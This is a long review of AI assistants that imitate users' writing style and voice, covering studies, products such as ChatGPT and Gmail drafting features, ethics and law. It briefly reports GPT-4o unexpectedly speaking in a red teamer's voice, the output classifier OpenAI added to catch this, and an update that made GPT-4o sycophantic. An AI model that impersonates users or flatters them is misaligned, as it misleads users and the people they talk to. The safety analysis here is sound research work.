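Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth measured how much models mirror a conversation's style without being asked to. They had sixteen models continue dialogues from three collections, then compared the continuations with what the human speaker had said next. The models strongly adopted the style of the preceding conversation, often more strongly than the people had.

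Larger models did this less, and so did models trained further to follow instructions. Commercial assistants are usually both large and trained this way, so they probably mirror their users less than the raw models in the study. The task also differed from ordinary use. The models were continuing a conversation between two people and had no character of their own to maintain, whereas an assistant with a standing instruction to be helpful and moderately formal has a style to return to.

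Even so, Brandt and Wang's fixed-style chatbot matched its users' style about as closely as their adaptive one did. A developer who wants an assistant to keep its own style would therefore have to test for drift toward the user's style, as well as leave out any feature that causes it.

### Style features in ChatGPT and Gmail

In September 2026, some ChatGPT users found a new setting called Writing Style. Stuff reports that a user posted a picture of it on 4 September and that its set-up screen offered to "write in your voice by referencing examples from your connected apps". *ChatGPT ahora puede imitar tu forma de escribir leyendo tus correos* (Luis A., 2026) lists the apps on the screen as Slack for messages, Google Drive and Notion for documents, and Gmail for email.

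The separate headings make sense because few people write to colleagues on Slack the way they write a proposal. They could also stop an assistant from writing to Ana's landlord in the style she uses with Tom. But Ana messages both her manager and her friends on Slack, so the type of app is only a rough guide to the audience.

According to Luis A., OpenAI confirmed to the news site BleepingComputer that it was experimenting with the feature but gave no launch date. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) list no launch of Writing Style between mid-August and 30 October. In the test, users had to deliberately connect their apps before ChatGPT could draw on them, but someone who connected Gmail months ago to search for a receipt may not think of it as a source of writing samples.

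Google's *Improvements To Help Me Write in Gmail* (2026) announced in May that "Help me write" could match the tone and style of a user's earlier emails. People who have this version must still ask for a draft, but according to Google's help page, the feature matches their style without explicit instructions if the draft is in English.

The same feature also takes details such as flight times, soccer schedules and hotel booking codes from the user's other emails and Drive files and adds them to the draft. Google says the business version draws on past chats too. If Ana has a physiotherapy appointment in her inbox, her refusal to Tom might mention it. Such details could make the draft harder to tell from her own writing than matching her style alone would. If she later wonders whether she wrote the message herself, a fact she thinks only she knew will seem like good evidence that she did.

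On 10 November 2026, Google (2026) began giving all adults with work or school accounts a "non-personalized" version of Gmail's "Help me write", which doesn't imitate the user's style. It is on by default, though users can turn it off and administrators can disable it for everyone. Many people will therefore have a drafting tool without having been asked, and some of them will have one that also copies their style. Recipients can't tell whether a message came from an account with the personalized version, because the draft is sent as an ordinary email and Google has announced no label for it.

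### Agents that use the user's accounts

If a message comes from Ana's phone number or email address, Tom will assume she wrote it, even if an assistant wrote it without imitating her. In August 2026, OpenAI introduced a plugin for Mac computers that can read and search a user's text messages and send new ones through Apple's Messages app. OpenAI says that, by default, ChatGPT asks the user to approve both the text and the recipients before it sends a message.

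OpenAI applies a similar rule to its health features. By default, ChatGPT can use health data from new connections without asking each time, but the company treats emailing a training plan to a running partner as a sensitive action that needs permission. It is reasonable to treat sending a message as riskier than reading private records, because the user can ignore a bad answer but can't recall a message that a friend has read.

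Users find it harder to keep approving an agent's actions when it works for long periods without them. OpenAI's dots, which began rolling out in September to some Pro and Business Premium subscribers, are agents that keep working between conversations. Users connect the apps a dot needs and decide what it may do alone. The more they allow, the less they will check in advance. A dot can exchange texts only with its user, and it does so as itself. This separate channel is useful because Ana would never have to wonder whether she had written a text that came from her dot.

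Since October, OpenAI's programming tool Codex has had a test feature, called composer predictions, that suggests the user's next message to the assistant. The suggestion appears in the message box after Codex replies, and the user can press Tab to accept it, then edit or send it. The feature draws on the current conversation and is on by default for eligible subscribers, who can switch it off.

Here the assistant drafts the user's messages to itself. This harms no third party, and the user loses little when the request is routine, such as "run the tests". But the assistant also relies on the user's messages to learn what the user wants. Bhat and colleagues found in interviews that people accept suggestions because they see nothing wrong with them. If that happens in Codex, the conversation record will contain instructions that look like the user's considered wishes but were written by the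 assistant.

### Cloned voices in calls and for people losing their speech

In translated calls, a cloned voice says what the speaker chose to say, in a language the speaker may not know. Google began offering this in its video-call service Meet in 2025, using a voice that resembles the speaker's. When Microsoft announced a similar interpreter for Teams in 2024, it said the software would simulate a person's voice only if that person consented, through a notice during the meeting or in the settings. Listeners will know that they are hearing a translation, but they may not realize that the warmth in the voice could come from the software, if translation systems alter voices as Zhou's three cloning systems did.

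A different problem is that the speaker may be unable to check the translation. Ana can reject an English draft that sounds wrong, but if the software renders her polite refusal as a blunt one in Japanese, the other person hears the bluntness in her voice, and she may never find out.

For people who are losing their speech, a voice clone may be the only way to keep a voice like their own. Apple added Personal Voice to the iPhone in 2023. The user records phrases while they can still speak, and the phone uses the recordings to build a voice that later speaks whatever the user types. The user writes every sentence, unlike with Gmail's drafts.

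Fidelity matters most in products that recreate a voice the user has lost. Zhou and colleagues point out that unfaithful cloning can erase traits that are part of someone's identity. A man who has spoken English with a Polish accent for forty years might get back a voice that his family doesn't recognise, and he could no longer record a better sample.

| System | When it imitates the user | What it uses | Notice to recipients |
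|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Writing Style (in testing) | After the user connects apps | Gmail, Slack, Google Drive, Notion | None announced |
| Gmail "Help me write", personalised version | Whenever the user requests a draft in English | Past emails and Drive files, plus chats in the business version | None announced |
| ChatGPT with Apple Messages | No style feature announced, but messages come from the user's account | Text-message conversations | None announced |
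| Codex composer predictions | By default, in the user's side of the chat | The current conversation | The recipient is the assistant |
| Teams interpreter | After the speaker consents | Live speech | The translation is obvious, the cloning less so |
| Apple Personal Voice | After the user records phrases | Those recordings and typed text | Left to the user |

### GPT-4o and the tester's voice

All of these products imitate people on purpose, but in August 2024 OpenAI disclosed that its GPT-4o model had done so by accident. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), a safety report on the model, describes rare cases during testing in which GPT-4o replied in a voice like the user's. OpenAI also released a recording in which, according to All Things How, the model shouts "No!" and then continues in a voice similar to that of the red teamer, a tester whose job was to find the model's faults.

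Earlier versions of ChatGPT could not have done this. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) explains that the original voice feature used three models in sequence. The first turned the user's speech into text, the second, a language model, wrote a reply, and the third read it aloud without receiving the user's audio. GPT-4o uses a single neural network to process and produce sound, so the user's voice is part of the input from which it generates a reply.

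OpenAI did not explain the failure in detail, but it looks like the spoken equivalent of mirroring. A model that continues a conversation has to track whose turn it is. GPT-4o received a sample of its assigned voice at the start of each conversation, and then the tester's speech. If it lost track of the turns and continued as the tester, it would have produced the tester's next words in the tester's voice. That would also explain the "No!", which sounds like a reply to the assistant.

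The company added two safeguards. First, it trained the model to stay in the voice it had been given, using recordings in a few preset voices, made with voice actors, as examples of ideal replies. Second, it added an output classifier, a separate program that checks the model's speech as it is generated. If the speaker doesn't match the chosen preset voice, the classifier blocks the output and the conversation ends.

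OpenAI reported the classifier's recall, which is the share of wrong voices it catches, and its precision, which is the share of its alarms that are correct.

| Language | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.96 | 1.0 |
| Other languages | 0.95 | 1.0 |

The perfect recall is reassuring, but how reassuring depends on the size of the test, which OpenAI did not give. If a classifier misses none of n wrong voices, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/n (at 95 per cent confidence), or 3 per cent with 100 examples. The recall figure also covers only what OpenAI calls "meaningful deviations" from the preset voice. The examples included other preset voices, assorted human samples and clips in which the model had used a voice from the prompt, so the test covered the kind of failure the tester experienced.

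Precision is easy to misread because it depends on how common the wrong voices are. If q is the share of conversations with a wrong voice, r the recall and f the share of normal conversations that set off a false alarm, then

precision = rq / (rq + f(1 − q)).

Suppose, for illustration, that half of the test conversations contained a wrong voice, but only one in 10,000 does in real use. A precision of 0.96 with perfect recall would then mean that the classifier wrongly flagged about 4 per cent of the normal test conversations. At that rate, it would cut off more than 400 normal conversations in real use for every one with a wrong voice. OpenAI is unlikely to have released a product that cut off 4 per cent of normal conversations, so the actual rate of false alarms is probably much lower, but it can't be calculated from the published precision. OpenAI acknowledged that conversations in languages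 other than English were cut off more often than necessary.

The classifier checks only for a change of speaker. It would probably miss an assistant that kept its preset voice but took on Ana's pace, pitch or accent, as Hoegen and colleagues' agent did with pitch, loudness and speed.

### What later voice models report

OpenAI replaced GPT-4o's voice feature in July 2026 with GPT-Live, which listens and speaks at the same time. By then, more than 150 million people a week were talking or dictating to ChatGPT. The new model still uses preset voices, and OpenAI describes it as "designed for conversation, not voice impersonation", with safeguards against imitating a real person. In October, the company added voices for several languages but did not add an option for users to use their own voice.

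The published evidence is thinner than it was in 2024. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) reports that, in tests without system-level safeguards, the model complied with company policy on voice cloning and impersonation. That is a stronger starting point than GPT-4o's, since it suggests that the model behaves well without a classifier to catch its mistakes. But the report gives no error rates. It also doesn't separate refusing requests to imitate someone from avoiding accidental imitation of the user, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI has fixed GPT-4o's fault of slipping into the user's voice. GPT-Live receives the user's audio while it is talking, which gives it more opportunity to confuse the two voices.

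At the end of July, OpenAI began adding SynthID, an audio watermark that software can detect, to supported recordings from GPT-Live. Anyone can submit a file to a public tool to check whether it came from OpenAI. This helps someone who doubts a voice message and has time to check it, but is little use to someone on the phone who has no reason to be suspicious. An audible notice would work better for such listeners. Zhou and colleagues mention services in South Korea that explicitly mark AI voices for their older customers.

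## Interviews and surveys of users and of the people they write to

Interviews and surveys can show what people want and fear from an assistant that imitates them, and which of its effects they notice, but not the effects they miss. Participants in *The AI Memory Gap* could be confident but wrong about whether something came from them or from the AI. So if a user told an interviewer that she always knows which sentences are hers, her answer would show only that she is confident.

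Many of the people in these studies also had to predict how they would feel about products that didn't exist yet. Their answers are better for identifying problems that might arise than for estimating how common those problems would be.

### Fears about being copied

Patrick Yung Kang Lee and colleagues (2023) showed 20 people eight imaginary scenarios about AI clones, which are interactive systems that use a real person's data to imitate their looks, conversation or behaviour. One of the researchers describes the results in *AI clones made from user data pose uncanny risks*, an article in The Conversation. Participants feared that a clone could exploit their identity and displace them, a fear the researchers call doppelgänger-phobia. They also worried about identity fragmentation, in which having a copy makes people feel less unique and less like one coherent person.

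Some concerns were about clones of other people. Participants thought a clone might misrepresent someone they knew, or that they might become too attached to it. For example, if Tom got used to chatting with a version of Ana who was always free and never in a bad mood, he might find the real Ana disappointing.

People who make their own clones also report some unease. In *Creating text-based AI clones of myself*, 12 people spent a week building chatbots that reflected their personality and values. At first they wanted the clones to perform particular roles, but they came to use them more to explore their own character. Unexpected replies from the clones led participants to question their identity. This resembles the fear of fragmentation, although people who volunteer to build a clone are probably less afraid of one than most.

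For *Social Media Clones*, Liu, Shirvani and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 users of Facebook, X and LinkedIn about eight possible products. One of these, Undercover Rejection, would turn down invitations, much as Ana's assistant does. Ten interviewees liked the idea of a clone that would keep up with their friends or introduce them to new contacts. One wanted to support his friends without "scrolling on social media constantly".

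A common worry was that the clone would treat everyone alike. One woman pointed out that she says things to a childhood friend that she wouldn't say to a colleague she met last week, and doubted that a clone would make that distinction. This is one reason many of the users wanted to supervise their clones directly.

Some participants expected to become more like their clones. One said he would copy only traits he already wanted to develop, which he saw as personal growth. Another imagined feeling pressure to match the clone to seem consistent. If Ana's assistant has been writing cheerful emails to her landlord for a month, she may feel she has to be cheerful when he comes to fix the boiler. She would know who wrote the emails, so a provenance record wouldn't help. Copying a trait she had always wanted would be compatible with her autonomy, but keeping up an act her assistant started is harder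 to endorse on reflection.

### Correcting the copy

A clone's owner and the people who talk to it may disagree about whether it has improved. In *Designing a feedback loop between a human and their AI clones*, Aoyama, Suganuma and colleagues (2026) worked with six professional science communicators at a museum. Over five days, the communicators' clones had more than 450 conversations with visitors. The communicators reviewed the conversations and edited the descriptions that guided the clones' behavior.

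The communicators' ratings of their clones rose significantly on nine of ten aspects of communication. Visitors' ratings on matching questions showed no overall change and changed significantly for only one of the six clones.

The communicators may have corrected details that only they could recognise. They may also have grown fonder of the clones by working on them, much as Perfect and Stark's students came to regard ideas as their own after improving them. Some used their clones to explore an idealised version of themselves, so a higher rating doesn't necessarily mean a closer likeness. Still, the work helped the communicators put into words strategies that they normally used without thinking, a benefit that visitors' ratings would not capture.

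People have stronger views about tone when the text is about their own lives. In *Rewriting the Self*, Yang, Yessenbayev and colleagues (2026) asked 28 people, all but one of them graduate students, to write about a recent stressful experience. OpenAI's GPT-4o then rewrote each account in the first person from a more constructive point of view, with instructions to keep the writer's style. Participants marked and edited the new version while explaining their reactions.

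About 61 per cent reported less negative emotion after reading the rewrite, but most also felt less ownership of the text. One participant thought the suggestions were valid but said, "This is not a way in which I would write things." Others called the language "robotic" or "way too healthy". A woman who had described worrying until the last moment complained that the model had smoothed over "all the jagged parts I wanted to keep".

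Some objections were about content rather than tone. One participant objected to a sentence about committing to embrace their identity because it was "not something that I feel confident to say out loud". Another corrected a misunderstanding about what had happened. Better style imitation would have fixed only the complaints about tone, and might have made the other problems harder to spot.

The interviews probably made people more critical than usual, because the researchers gave them editing tools and asked them to explain each change. Röttger's participants seldom changed the AI's paragraphs. But they were writing about political proposals, and people may be less particular about those than about their own troubles.

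### People who gain from imitation

Without a voice like their own, people who lose their speech often have to use a stranger's. Patients who have had much of the tongue removed because of cancer often describe losing their voice as a change to who they are, according to *The tongue may not move, but the voice will*. In *Banking on My Voice*, a person with motor neurone disease, which gradually weakens the muscles used for speech, describes cloning their voice from a short recording made before the illness. They had found earlier systems discouraging, but with the clone "I could once again hear myself speak".

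Many people who rely on speech devices have no such recording. In *Me, Myself, and My Voice*, Weinberg, Hong and colleagues (2026) surveyed users of these devices. They kept 53 of the 692 responses and discarded the rest, some of which AI had evidently written. Three-quarters of the 53 users rated it important that their voice reflect their cultural identity, and 57 per cent gave low ratings for how easily they could personalise it. An Australian who had tried Apple's Personal Voice said the result "sounded very American" and never used it. Zhou's experiments, in which cloning software weakened foreign accents, suggest this may be a common problem.

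The researchers also interviewed six users and generated new voices for them from written descriptions. One was a Black man whose device made him sound like "a white man and a robot". He chose a voice that reminded him of his late stepfather. An Argentine man had spoken for years through "Rodrigo", a synthetic Mexican voice, and built a career in radio with it. When he sent friends clips of Argentine voices, they replied, "that's not you". A voice can evidently become part of someone's identity through long use, even if it was a poor match at first.

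A third participant said the new voices suited her, then admitted, "I had to give you something." Polite answers are a risk in any interview, especially when the interviewer has just made something for the participant.

Tobias Weinberg lost his speech at fifteen and talks by typing. For *I, Robot?* (2025), a study he led, he recorded seven months of his side of conversations, nearly 20,000 messages, and fine-tuned a model on them to suggest how to finish his sentences. He then used it for three months and kept a diary. It helped most when he explained his research or moved between languages. In one message to a Venezuelan acquaintance that mixed Spanish and English, he typed eight of the 25 words and took the other 17 from suggestions that he felt expressed his bilingual identity.

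The imitation also had drawbacks. While recording his messages, he avoided some jokes because he didn't want the model to learn them. The finished model's output mentioned his religious background when he was introducing himself to academics. Once, while describing a study, he accepted an accurate ending that he had not originally intended to say. His diary could record only the changes he noticed, so it may omit others.

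Second-language writers might also benefit. Yang and colleagues cite research in which AI help reduced people's anxiety about expressing emotion and handling cultural nuance. But these writers may not want a faithful imitation of their old emails, which contain the mistakes and stiffness they hope to escape. They may prefer to sound in English as they do in their first language, which would require samples in that language and a model that can carry over their humour and formality. A contributor to *Voices of Freelance Professional Writers on AI* (2025) called chatbots "amazing" at translating into Hausa, a West African language, but said that they struggled with tone and cultural fit. There is much less evidence that imitation helps second-language writers than that it helps people who have lost their speech.

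Other people want help with standard English but don't want software to imitate how their community talks. Basoah, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *Should AI Mimic People?*, interviewed 13 Black Americans and watched them use Google Docs and ChatGPT. Many valued the help in sounding professional. But they found it hurtful when the tools failed to recognise names and expressions common among Black Americans, as if the technology "wasn't built for us". They were also uncomfortable when a tool tried to write in African American English, because they wondered why it had made that assumption. An assistant that had learned the dialect from the user's own messages would at least have a better basis for using it.

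### Friends who talk to the copy

Liu and colleagues also studied the people users write to. Six of the users each supplied 100 of their messages and invited three friends. The researchers put the messages into a prompt for GPT-4, and each of the 18 friends chatted with the resulting clone for five minutes, knowing it was an AI.

Some friends were good at spotting the clones' mistakes. One asked a clone about the worst film it had ever seen, and it named *The Room*, a popular answer online. The friend knew the real user had never watched it, and trusted the clone less after that. Another found a clone much friendlier than the person it imitated and compared the experience to being "catfished", or tricked by someone with a fake online identity.

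Several friends said that a clone would influence them more if they didn't know the person well. But people who don't know the person well are also the least able to notice the clone's mistakes. Tom would know that a joke was out of character for Ana, but her new landlord might base his first impression of her on it.

Users and friends also disagreed about what to do if a clone made a mistake. All the users said they would take responsibility and try to put things right, and many would contact the other person directly. Most friends said they would ignore a minor mistake to avoid an awkward conversation, and would raise a problem only if it was serious and the friendship close. If Tom finds one of Ana's messages strange and says nothing, she can't apologise for it and will think the assistant is working well.

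The friends' biggest complaint was about effort. Six of the 18 said they would be displeased if someone used a clone to introduce themselves or keep a friendship going, and one said this could affect whether they wanted to continue the relationship. A more accurate clone would not resolve this complaint, because it would still save its owner time without saving the friend any. One friend, however, praised the clone's quick, relevant answers as a way to learn about somebody new, and a few thought using a clone would make a person seem efficient or resourceful.

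All the participants were under 35, and the friends knew from the start that they were talking to a clone. The study therefore provides little evidence about how older people would react, or how anyone would feel if they found out only later.

Weinberg's diary records a real reaction from one friend, who told him, "I am always thinking if you or AI is talking to me." Yet Weinberg had accepted suggestions in only 153 of 6,564 messages, or about 2 per cent. His friends often read his screen as he typed and saw the suggestions appear, so they were more aware of the AI than Tom would be. But the example shows that people can suspect AI involvement even in messages someone wrote without help.

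### The cost of telling people, and of not telling them

Experiments on ordinary AI writing suggest that senders lose trust when they disclose that they used AI. Liu and colleagues cite one in which people trusted the writers of emails less after learning that AI was involved. In another, by Maurice Jakesch and others, people distrusted Airbnb profiles more when they thought AI had written them. Senders who don't disclose their use of AI can therefore lose trust too, if the recipient suspects it.

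How much disclosing AI use hurts the sender probably depends on the message. Yang and colleagues cite research in which people found AI-written apologies hollow and wanted more personal signs of regret before they would forgive. Tom mainly needs to know whether Ana is coming on Saturday, so he would probably mind less if she told him AI wrote her refusal than if she told him it wrote her apology for forgetting his birthday.

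Some senders think it is kinder to hide the AI. *Beyond Authenticity* (Li, Wu and colleagues) describes sessions in which five researchers talked to an avatar with the lead author's face and voice, and imagined using something similar with their own families abroad. One wanted it to "report good news and hide bad news" so that their parents wouldn't worry. Some would have hidden from relatives that the avatar was artificial if the truth might upset them. Others valued small flaws as a reminder that it was not the real person. Nobody asked the relatives, who might have preferred to hear from their own child even if the news was bad.

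It is unclear whether disclosure harms the sender more or less when the assistant has imitated their style. Earp's participants gave writers more credit when the model had been trained on the writers' own work, so Tom might mind less if he learned that the assistant had copied Ana's style. But the participants were judging a stranger's blog post, not a message sent to them. If Tom found out by accident, the imitation could make his reaction worse, because it would have removed clues that might have let him guess.

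Recipients want to know when AI wrote a message, but by trusting the sender less when they are told, they give other senders a reason to keep quiet. A simple calculation shows who gains from disclosure. Let p be the share of messages that AI wrote, and d the share of those that come with a notice. If recipients have no other clues, the probability that AI wrote a message without a notice is

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

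Suppose, for illustration, that AI wrote 40 per cent of messages. If nobody discloses this, the probability that any given message was written by AI is 40 per cent. If half of the senders who used AI disclose it, the probability for the remaining messages falls to 0.2/0.8, or 25 per cent. Each disclosure makes everyone else's messages more believable, including those of people hiding their use of AI, but only the sender who disclosed loses trust.

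Style imitation makes this conflict worse. Tom can often recognise a chatbot's polished sentences without relying on a notice, but he loses that clue if the assistant writes like Ana. Instead of marking each message, Ana could tell him once that she sometimes uses an assistant, but he might then start to wonder about all her messages, as Weinberg's friend did.

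## Which defaults assistants should adopt

Most people never change a product's settings, so whoever chooses the defaults decides how an assistant treats most of its users. Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein (2003) showed how strong the effect can be by asking 161 people online whether they would be organ donors. When people had to opt in, 42 per cent agreed to donate, compared with 79 per cent when they had to choose without a default. When they had to opt out, 82 per cent remained donors. Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues (2019) combined 58 studies of defaults and found an average effect of about two-thirds of a standard deviation, although a few defaults had no effect or the opposite of the intended one.

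The third group suggests that most people were willing to donate and that the opt-in form hid this. Similarly, users may leave style imitation off because they never found the setting, or leave it on because they never thought about it. Usage figures are therefore a poor guide to which default people want, and choosing one requires a view of what it should protect.

### Three accounts of autonomy

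On some theories, people's autonomy depends on whether they endorse their own motives. Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) distinguishes wanting something from wanting to act on that desire. An unwilling addict wants a drug but also wants not to act on that desire. Gerald Dworkin's *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988) describes autonomy as the capacity to reflect critically on one's preferences and either accept them or try to change them. On these views, Ana loses no autonomy by letting an assistant write in her style if she would stand by both the arrangement and what the assistant sends.

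A user may endorse what an assistant writes because it imitates her voice. If Ana approves of "honestly it'd finish off the shops" because it sounds like her, rereading it won't help, since it will still sound like her. Dworkin required the reflection itself to be free of influences such as manipulation and deception, a condition he called procedural independence. An assistant that imitates a user openly could meet this condition more easily than one that does so without her knowledge.

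John Christman's *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991) bases autonomy on how a person's desires developed. Roughly, a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if they did not resist its development, or would not have resisted had they paid attention to it. They must also be able to judge this without self-deception or anything else that blocks reflection. Christman wrote about desires, but the test extends naturally to opinions. Two neighbours could oppose a road closure for the same reasons, yet only one might pass the test, because the other would be unhappy to learn where those reasons came from.

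On this account, Ana has a claim to information about how her opinions formed, even if she is happy with them now. The test is only whether she would object if she knew. She can't be expected to trace every opinion, because people absorb most of theirs from friends, parents and newspapers and have long forgotten the details. The test is hard to apply because the answer is hypothetical, but an assistant can at least keep the information she would need to answer it.

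Andy Clark and David Chalmers (1998) challenge the assumption that the assistant is an outside influence. In *The Extended Mind*, a man called Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he learns in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address in it. Clark and Chalmers argue that even before he looked, he believed the museum was there, just as someone with a good memory would. They argue this because he always has the notebook, can consult it easily, and automatically trusts what he finds in it. He also consciously accepted each entry at some point, though they are less sure that this is necessary for belief.

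An assistant that has Ana's old messages and is always on her phone might meet the first three conditions. If it does, an update that changes how it writes would interfere with her thinking, and telling Tom that it helped might seem as unnecessary as telling him she had used her memory. But the assistant fails the fourth condition, because Otto had already accepted what he wrote in his notebook, whereas Ana has never considered the sentences the assistant generates. Without that condition, the theory would awkwardly imply that the less she checks the assistant's sentences, the more they count as her own thoughts.

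The extended-mind view therefore better supports an assistant that retrieves what Ana has said before than one that invents new opinions in her style. It also strengthens her claim to control the assistant, since Otto owns his notebook and no company can rewrite it overnight.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic want their models to do

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives each of its rules a level of authority. Users can't override root rules, but they can override user-level rules with an explicit instruction and guidelines through context alone, such as their tone. OpenAI prefers to make rules guidelines where possible, to avoid being paternalistic. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list December 2025 and August 2026 revisions to this October 2025 version, mainly about teenagers and false premises, but mention no change to the rules on tone, accents or drafting.

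OpenAI's rules call for some mirroring in text. The assistant should be professional by default, but if a user opens with "yooooooooo", OpenAI recommends replying "Yo! What's up?" and classes "Hello! How can I assist you today?" as a violation. Because the professional default is a guideline, the user's way of typing counts as permission to depart from it. In speech, however, the assistant must not change its accent or way of speaking during a conversation unless the user explicitly asks. For example, it shouldn't adopt a Nepalese accent when someone mentions Mount Everest.

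OpenAI says that the assistant must never steer users towards an agenda of its own, including by selective emphasis, because forming opinions is "a core part of human autonomy and personal identity". The assistant may still argue for almost any side on request. Neither rule clearly covers Ana's request for "a message to the neighbours" about the road. She hasn't asked for an argument for either side, and a model that happens to suggest arguments against the closure may have no agenda.

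The drafting rules are also in tension. Before writing a Valentine's card from a user to their husband, the assistant should ask about the tone and any shared memories. Elsewhere, OpenAI favours a complete email over a partial one that leaves the user with more work. By default, the assistant should not mislead third parties such as Tom, but the user can explicitly override this. The rule describes lying by omission in terms of what the user understands, so it is unclear whether it covers leaving Tom unaware of the assistant.

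*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, relies more on judgement than on rules. Claude should respect users' right to make decisions about their own lives and care about their long-term wellbeing without being paternalistic. If someone asks for better flow in an essay, Claude should not make substantive changes to the content. It should also follow users' unstated preferences, which could justify imitating Ana's style when drafting for her, even if she hasn't asked for it. The document also rules out influence that bypasses people's rational agency, but it doesn't treat a persuasive essay written at the user's request as a lie.

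Askell and colleagues acknowledge that rules are more predictable than judgement and make violations easier to identify. Those advantages matter for imitation because users will struggle to notice when it has gone too far. Anthropic has a firmer rule about personas, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*. Claude must never deceive people into thinking they are talking with a person, or deny being an AI to a user who sincerely asks, even while playing a different AI persona. This seems to rule out posing as Ana in a live chat with Tom, but not drafting an email that she sends herself.

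Publishing rules also doesn't guarantee that assistants will follow them. *SpecEval* (2025) cites an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o sycophantic, although OpenAI's rules prohibited this. Developers would need to test for unwanted imitation as well as forbid it.

### Transparency duties in the European Union

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires some disclosure of AI content and AI conversations. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that these duties began to apply on 2 August 2026, whatever a system's risk classification. Generative systems on the market before that date had until 2 December 2026 to comply with the duty to mark synthetic content, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The Luxembourg industry federation FEDIL states that breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

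The Act distinguishes providers, which develop AI systems, from deployers, which use them. Providers must make sure people know when they are interacting with an AI, unless this is obvious, and must mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a way software can detect. Deployers must visibly disclose deepfakes and some AI-generated text on matters of public interest. But the definition of a deployer excludes people using AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so the Act imposes no duty on Ana for most of what she sends to Tom.

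| Situation | Probable duty under Article 50 |
|---|---|
| Ana sends Tom a text message that her assistant drafted | The provider marks the text for software to detect, unless the assistant only did standard editing |
| The assistant chats with Tom by itself | The provider makes sure Tom knows it is an AI, unless this is obvious |
| Ana sends Tom a voice message in her cloned voice | The provider marks the audio, but Ana doesn't have to tell him |
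| Ana's employer publishes a realistic clip in her cloned voice | The employer discloses that the clip is artificial |
| A campaign group publishes an AI-written article about a public issue | The group discloses this, unless a person reviewed the article and someone takes editorial responsibility |

Under the Act, a deepfake is content that resembles something real, such as a person, and would falsely appear authentic. The clip Ana's employer made can therefore be a deepfake even though she consented to it. The exemption for reviewed text is broader than the memory and opinion experiments would support, because someone can review a text carefully and still adopt a view they didn't start with. But Article 50 is meant to inform audiences, and it does little to protect writers from their own assistants.

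### Laws on voice likeness

In the United States, protection for voices grew out of cases about celebrities. In 1988, a federal appeals court allowed Bette Midler to sue Ford over an advertisement in which another singer imitated her. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 protects everyone's voice and explicitly covers simulations. It can also make people liable for distributing software whose main purpose is to produce a particular person's voice without permission.

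Other laws regulate consent more closely. Since January 2025, a contract term that allows a digital replica to replace a performer's work has been unenforceable in California if the contract lacks a reasonably specific description of the intended uses and neither a lawyer nor a union represented the performer. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires companies to obtain a written release before collecting a voiceprint, and to destroy it once it has served its purpose or within three years of the person's last interaction with them, whichever comes first. Whether the speaker description inside a cloning system counts as a voiceprint may depend on whether it can identify someone. The descriptions in Google's early system were trained to do so.

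In February 2024, the US Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices are "artificial" under a 1991 law on telephone calls. The law generally requires callers to get the recipient's consent before using an artificial voice, so an assistant that phones Tom in Ana's voice might need his permission as well as hers.

Writing style has much weaker protection. Copyright may cover Ana's emails, but it doesn't cover her habit of skipping the greeting and joking about her knee. The EU's general data protection law gives her some control over the messages as personal data, including the right to withdraw consent and, in many cases, to have the data erased. Where no such law applies, she depends mostly on the settings the company offers.

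### When the assistant speaks to its user

When an assistant speaks to Ana, it should by default use a voice that isn't hers. People confused imagined and heard words more often when the voices were alike, so a different voice gives her an extra clue to who said something. Nobody has shown that silent listeners mistake a clone's sentences for their own thoughts, which is a good reason not to ban cloned voices. It is a weaker reason to reject this default, because users would lose little. In the fitness study, a cloned voice did not measurably improve performance, and people liked the voice designed for the robot as much as a clone of their own.

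A choice of preset voices would be enough to keep assistants from sounding like their users by default, since few users will happen to sound like one. Software could measure each user's voice and choose a very different one, but the company would then have to collect a description of the user's voice to avoid imitating it. Users who want to rehearse a speech in their own voice, or who find it helpful to hear encouragement in that voice, could turn cloning on.

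An assistant should also keep a consistent style in writing. Users get no chance to agree to being mirrored, and people in the adaptation-paradox experiment liked a chatbot less when its style followed theirs. But an assistant can be too consistent. In OpenAI's greeting example, a formal reply to "yooooooooo" would be tiresome. People also adapt to each other all the time without harming anyone's autonomy.

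Assistants could adapt their length and formality by default, without copying a user's personal expressions or dialect unless asked. Giving short replies to short messages, or dropping formalities with someone who is chatting, makes an assistant easier to use. Adopting Ana's "knackered", her missing apostrophes or her dialect does little to make its replies clearer, and it takes over wording that she may think of as her own. Developers could use Blevins's directional measure to test whether a user's unusual expressions make the assistant more likely to use them in its next reply. Some repetition is necessary, since Ana will expect the assistant to use her names for people and places.

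This would require a small change to OpenAI's system. Imitating a user's personal style would move to the user level, where it requires an explicit request, while general formality would remain a guideline.

### When the assistant writes for its user

The case for imitating a user's writing style only on request rests on the experiment in which imitation raised people's sense of ownership while they contributed less of the text. If imitation makes users feel that a draft is more theirs than it is, they should at least know why, and they are more likely to know if they asked for it. A plain draft by default also gives them a reason to stop and find their own words.

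However, plain drafts can also change how people come across. AI-written paragraphs made people sound more confident and extreme than their own did, and an assistant that knew Ana's habits could keep the "probably" she would normally write. Many people who ask for an email presumably want it to sound like them, and would never find a setting buried in a menu. Johnson and Goldstein's third group suggests that requiring a choice would be better. The first time Ana requests a draft, the assistant could show her a plain version and offer to learn from messages she selects. It could remember her answer for messages to friends and ask again when she first writes to her landlord.

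When a message expresses an opinion, substance matters more than style, so the assistant should ask Ana what she thinks before writing it in her name. The safest time to ask is before she has read a draft, because one-sided suggestions changed people's opinions even when researchers warned them about the bias. The question should be open, since one like "Shall I say you're against it?" already suggests an answer.

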